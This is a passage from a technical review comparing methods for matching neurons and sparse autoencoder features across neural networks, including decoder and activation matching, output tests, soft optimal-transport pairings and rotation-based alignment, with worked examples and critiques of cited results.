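In the second row, the two features have nearly the same direction but are often active on different patches. The error exceeds 1, so removing the partner approximates removing the first feature less well than removing nothing does.

The third row is for the usual cut-off of 0.7. For given cosines, the error is smallest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$, so a pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same patches.

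The last two rows describe the same pair of features in opposite orders, and the test gives different results even though a pairing is symmetric. Removing the weaker feature is an acceptable substitute for removing the stronger one, but not the reverse, because the error is relative to the effect of the first feature, the one being replaced.

Li's shuffled copies of trained SAEs isolate the role of activations. In each copy, every feature keeps its decoder direction but receives another feature's encoder row and bias. Matching the original to the copy by decoders gives a cosine of exactly 1 for every pair, yet none of the 640 pairs passed the output test. To check the test, Li also made copies with the features reordered and rescaled without changing their contributions, and all 640 of those pairs passed.

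Activation matching would do no better on a shuffled copy. It would pair each feature with the one that received its encoder row, so their activations would agree perfectly but their directions would usually be unrelated. With $\rho=1$, $r=1$ and $c$ near 0, the layer error is about 2. The effect of removing a feature depends on both when it is active and what it adds, so a method that compares only one of these can match features whose removal has different effects.

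### Predicting the result from weights or activations

Li compared two ways of predicting which pairs pass the output test. The cosine rule uses only weights and predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. Li fitted both thresholds on the design setting. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. On the original photographs, the cosine rule was wrong for 2.2% to 3.4% of pairs and the layer rule for 0.9% to 1.3%.

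Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, so it is important to check the rule on new data. The table shows the number of wrong predictions among the 2,560 pairs on the new photographs, with a limit of 0.246 that Li refitted on the design setting. The middle row uses only the activation cosine, with a threshold of about 0.93.

| Rule | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
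|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder cosines | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Activation cosine alone | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| Layer error | 42 | 27 | 28 |

The layer rule also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on a second sample of features. Activations alone predicted the result better than weights in both DINOv2 settings and about as well as weights for SigLIP. This is some evidence that activations are a better guide to a feature's effect, but the comparison is uneven because decoder matching had already chosen every pair. The activation rule was therefore tested only on pairs whose directions were as close as a one-to-one matching could make them.

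At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule takes about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. It cannot replace the output test entirely, because later layers can enlarge a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45, and this disagreement persisted on a third set of photographs that Li had not used to find it.

### Would activation matching have found better partners?

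Li tested only the pairs that decoder matching produced and did not pair the features again by their activations, so the results cannot show whether activation matching would have produced better pairs.

The closest thing to an alternative pairing is a search for features in the second SAE whose contributions at the edited layer best reproduce those of the first feature. The search could combine up to eight features, but it passed 304, 1,058 and 1,795 cases, almost the same as the decoder match's 304, 1,057 and 1,790. In the design setting, Li also tested the search with only one feature, and it passed 41% of cases, the same as the decoder match.

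This search uses both directions and activations, so it is not activation matching, but its results limit how much any new pairing could help. At DINOv2 layer 6, 2,048 pairs had at least one cosine of 0.7 or less. For 1,953 of them, the search found no feature in the second SAE whose removal would match the first feature's contribution better than removing nothing. Activation matching chooses from the same features, so it could hardly have found a good match for the first feature in these pairs. It might still choose different partners for other features, with better or worse results.

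A direct comparison would match Li's SAEs by activations and run the output test on every feature that the two methods pair differently. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that comes close. It evaluates several methods of matching SAEs across seeds by the effects of removing features and substituting one for another.

Activation-based matching has a clearer advantage when the two SAEs come from different layers of one model. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each feature by the inputs that activate it most, weighted by activation strength. They report that this matches features more accurately than comparing decoder vectors does. They argue that decoders at different layers learn to reconstruct different kinds of activations, so their directions are not really comparable.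 SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer do not have this problem. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) adds that a high decoder cosine between layers does not establish that the earlier feature influences the later one.

### Features that match but are never active

An SAE feature's decoder direction can match a known signal almost perfectly even if the feature is never active when that signal is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests for this in a toy network that compresses 32 known signals into 8 numbers and represents 22 of the signals well. Bal matched each signal to an SAE feature by decoder cosine, presented the signal alone 500 times and recorded whether the feature was ever active.

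In the first run, 2 of the 22 matched features were never active in a good SAE, and 17 of the 22 (77%) were never active in a deliberately poor one. The abstract describes the 77% as a share of the features that passed the recovery threshold, a cosine of 0.90. That cannot be right, because only about 11% of the signals passed the threshold in the poor SAE. Most of the 17 were therefore bad matches to begin with.

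A second run controlled the computation more strictly, so its results are fairer. In the good SAE, all 22 signals passed the threshold, and 2 of the matched features (9%) were never active. In the poor SAE, 18 signals passed, and 3 of the matched features (17%) were never active. The matches to these five inactive features had cosines from 0.986 to 0.9998.

All five had the same cause. The toy network had stored two signals along one axis, in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single feature for that axis. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, so both signals matched this feature, but the feature is active only for the positive one. A rule that kept the sign would have given the other signal a cosine of about −1 and rejected the match. The second run is therefore a strong argument against using absolute cosines, as Jedryszek and Crook do, and a weaker one against decoder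 matching in general. (On a different operating system, the same code produced one further inactive match, at a cosine of 0.92, that did not involve opposite signs.)

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by example sentences. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, which is too few to estimate a rate. One of the seven matched features was never active.

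The audit also shows how much the answer depends on the type of edit. Removing a feature that is never active changes nothing, but steering can still have an effect because it adds a chosen amount of the feature's decoder direction whether or not the feature would have been active. When Bal steered with the five features, using the correct sign, the output for the matched signal rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other signals.

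Steering doesn't use the encoder, so Li's shuffled copies would pass a steering test perfectly, even though every pair fails when the features are removed. A close decoder match is therefore enough to steer a model with a feature from another seed. To remove the feature or use it as a detector, a researcher also needs to know that its partner is active on the same inputs.

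## What if a unit has no single counterpart?

Weight matching and activation matching both return a permutation, so both assume that every unit has exactly one partner. If network B has no single unit like unit 17 of network A, both methods still pair unit 17 with whichever unit the other pairs leave over. B may not compute unit 17's feature at all, or several of its units may compute it together, with none a good match alone.

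### Four networks trained on ImageNet

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tested how well units pair up across networks. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet from different initial weights, all with a design close to AlexNet, an influential early network. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 58.6% to 58.9%. They recorded every unit's activations over the whole validation set and correlated them with those of each unit in the same layer of another network.

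Li and colleagues paired the units of two networks under two rules. One was one-to-one matching. The other matched each unit of the first network with its most correlated unit in the second, even if that unit already had a partner. For most units, especially those with high correlations, both rules gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching will produce five good pairs and give the sixth filter an almost unrelated partner.

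Free choice did not give every unit a good partner either. In the first layer, the correlations fell from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Many units had no match with a correlation above 0.5, especially in the later layers:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

These figures come from a single pair of networks. They do not seem to depend much on using correlation, because mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar pairs. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

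A unit without a match may be unique to its network, or the other network may spread the same information over a group of units. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units predicted each unit fairly well, with an error of 0.24, compared with 0.17 when the map could use every unit. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units gave an error of 0.39, compared with 0.37 with every unit.

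The paper concludes that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but divide them into units differently. This experiment supports that conclusion only for the first two layers. In the other three, the error was 0.43 to 0.48 even without a penalty, little better than the error of about 0.5 under the strongest penalty, which made the map almost useless. Most units in those layers had no good partner, and the linear map does not show whether a group of units could replace one.

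### One unit against two

A small example shows what each matching method does with a divided role. Let the three inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent and never negative, like the activations of an earlier ReLU layer. The two networks have these weights:

| Unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 2, 0) | 1 |
| A2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| B1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| B2 | (0, 2, 0) | 1 |

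No weighted sum is negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and both networks output $x_1+2x_2$. A1 produces all of network A's output and A2 has no effect on it, while B1 and B2 each produce part of network B's output. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have standard deviations of 3 and 1, respectively.

| Pairing | Product of all weights | Sum of correlations | Output after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1, A2–B2 | 2 | 0.83 | $x_1+1.5x_2+0.25x_3$ |
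| A1–B2, A2–B1 | 5 | 0.55 | $0.75x_1+2x_2+0.25x_3$ |

Weight matching pairs A1 with B2, which has the larger weight. Activation matching pairs A1 with B1, which varies more. Each method pairs A1 with only one part of its counterpart and pairs the other part with A2, which is unrelated to it. These are the only two possible permutations, and neither averaged network computes the right function. Fitting a sparse linear map would recover the correspondence, because A1's activation is exactly the sum of B1's and B2's.

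A correlation cut-off can make a unit seem to have no counterpart when its role is actually divided among several units. If $k$ uncorrelated units contribute equally to A1's activation, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with A1, which is 0.71 for two units, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore excludes every unit in an even three-way split, and a cut-off of 0.5 excludes every unit in an even five-way split. Similarly, if $k$ perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to another vector, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with that vector.

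Models such as CLIP represent pictures and captions in one shared space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on that space may still use one feature for a concept in pictures and another for the same concept in text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on pictures and captions and located the features for 65 kinds of object. The picture and text directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.49.

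Lee and colleagues prove that a simplified SAE whose features are very rarely active gives each direction its own feature if it has enough features. A smaller SAE has to merge some directions. If it merges two equally strong directions with a cosine of 0.49, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.86 with each. With a cosine cut-off of 0.7, matching the larger SAE to the smaller one by free choice would count both of the larger SAE's features as shared, while one-to-one matching could count only one.

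### Unstable features in recurring subspaces

Two SAEs of the same size can also divide the same space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs and stable if it reappears in at least 95%. In their main setting, about 10% of features were unstable and about half were stable. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% were still unstable. Many unstable features seem to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

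To test whether unstable features from different runs occupy the same part of the space, Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions of the unstable features in run $s$ as the columns of a matrix $X_s$. They then found the $r$ directions that best summarise the unstable features of another run, $a$. If $\Pi_a$ projects onto those directions, the share of run $s$ that they capture is

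$$\frac{\|\Pi_aX_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}.$$

A share of 1 would mean that all the unstable features of run $s$ lie in the subspace found in run $a$. The share captured across runs was close to the share captured when both sets of directions came from the same run, so the features seem to change from run to run while their subspace stays much the same.

But the subspace is large. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. By this measure, the unstable features occupied 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of any unrelated directions, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not report this baseline for GPT-2.

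A second test provides better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to other runs. It worked almost as well on those, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features must therefore occupy a recognisable region that recurs across runs, even though their individual directions do not.

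They also built an artificial dataset to see how this could happen. Of its 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces that the SAEs learned for them overlapped more than expected by chance.

The low rate is surprising if the learned features lay in the plane. Two directions in a plane have a cosine above 0.7 when they are less than about 45 degrees apart, so four evenly spread features would match every direction. Either each run had very few features in the plane, or many of the learned features pointed partly out of it. If many pointed partly out of it, different choices of direction within a shared plane would not fully explain the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their model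 shows one possible cause but does not prove that this cause accounts for every unstable feature.

If every run fills the same subspace with features, even a stable feature might have passed the cut-off only by resembling a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues tested this by measuring how close each feature was to its ten nearest neighbours in its own SAE. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than others, contrary to their expectation. The activations of matched features also correlated most strongly in the most crowded tenth, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the least crowded tenth. Stable features therefore seem to have individual counterparts. This result is compatible with the subspace explanation for unstable features, which Lim and colleagues did not test.

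### Soft pairings

Optimal transport, a theory of the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another, allows a unit to have several partial partners. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, used it to compare layers of different sizes. Let the layers have $N_A$ and $N_B$ units. Each unit of A sends out $1/N_A$ of the material, and each unit of B receives $1/N_B$. The amounts sent from unit $i$ to unit $j$ form a table $P$, called a soft permutation, and the method chooses the table that minimises

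$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|z_i^A-z_j^B\|^2,$$

where $z_i^A$ lists the responses of A's unit $i$ to a set of inputs. If A has one unit and B has two, A's unit sends half of its material to each.

Soft matching only partly solves the problem of a divided role. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that when both layers have the same number of units, the best table is an ordinary permutation. Soft matching would therefore give A1 in the example above a single partner.

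Layers of different sizes can still produce forced matches. Suppose A has two units and B has three, where B1 and B2 divide the role of A1, and B3 is a copy of A2. A1 holds only 1/2 of the material, but B1 and B2 must together receive 2/3. The missing 1/6 has to come from A2, which has nothing in common with either. The table would show A2 as a partial match for B1 or B2 only because the totals must balance.

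Networks may also represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Each unit then carries parts of several features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two models may contain the same features arranged differently across their units. Soft matching compares units rather than features, so it can give such models a low score.

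### Comparing the regions where units are active

Kutomanov's method compares ReLU units by which inputs activate them. A unit with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$ is active wherever $w^\top x+b>0$, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary in input space. Kutomanov argues that this region is the best basis for comparing units because it determines which inputs the unit responds to and changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. Computing how much two regions overlap is infeasible in high dimensions, so the method takes a sample of inputs and gives each unit a signature that records which of those inputs activate it.

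Before matching, the method removes units that are always or never active on the sample and merges units with identical signatures. This handles exact duplicates, but not a role split between units that are active on different sets of inputs. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the earlier example are each zero half the time, independently. A1 is then active on 3/4 of inputs, and B1 and B2 are each active on 1/2. Both are at a distance of 1/3 from A1, so the signatures give no basis for choosing between them. A1 is active exactly when B1 or B2 is, but the method only pairs single units, so it never compares A1 with the two combined.

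Kutomanov tested the method on two networks with 32 hidden units, trained from different starting weights to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. The paper gives the average distance between paired units as 0.156, but the distances it lists average 0.183. Half of the pairs are less than 0.1 apart, so at least half of the units have close partners.

Two pairs have distances of about 0.82, so only about 18% of the points that activate either unit activate both. Together, these pairs account for more than a quarter of the total distance. When Kutomanov repeated the matching with compressed signatures, which are faster to compare, 28 of the 32 units had the same match as before, and the matches of these two poorly matched units were swapped. Such cases are not visible in an average over all pairs, so it is better to report the distance for each pair and leave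 the worst ones unmatched.

### What looser matching gives up

The more freedom a mapping has, the more two networks will seem to share. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* also considers Procrustes alignment, which may rotate or reflect one network's activations to fit the other's, and linear prediction, which may use any linear map. Every permutation is a special case of Procrustes alignment, and every rotation or reflection is a linear map, so each step matches the data used for fitting at least as well as the one before. Some of any improvement may come from the added freedom rather than from similarity between the networks. With 512 units and only 400 images, a linear map can usually reproduce any set of responses exactly, even random ones, so researchers need to test the map on new images.

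Looser matching also makes it harder to say which unit is shared. If a sparse map predicts A1 from B1 and B2, a researcher can still examine those two units, but a rotation that mixes all 512 units doesn't single out any to examine. The subspace of unstable SAE features doesn't single out particular units either. A researcher could remove the whole subspace from GPT-2, but that would take out well over half of the dimensions, including much that is unrelated to any given feature.

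*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) therefore favours methods that preserve the responses of single units over those that ignore rotation. This makes sense for hidden units because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Suppose that two units in network A have pre-activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that network B has the same signals rotated by 45 degrees, $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$. Before the ReLU, a rotation maps one network's signals exactly onto the other's. But if $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-1$, A's activations after the ReLU are 1 and 0, while both of B's are 0. No rotation can recover A's activations from B's, so the two layers compute different things from the same information.

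How strong this argument is depends on whether the nonlinearity changes anything on the inputs that occur. In the example of the divided role, no weighted sum was negative, so network B could divide A1's work without affecting the output. If $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$ could occur, A would output 0 and B would output 1. Individual units therefore matter most when their ReLUs switch on and off at different inputs.

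The argument is weaker for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE also applies a nonlinear function to its features, but that function is part of the SAE, not the language model. So even though the SAE has to represent a shared subspace with particular directions, this is not evidence that the model uses those directions rather than others.
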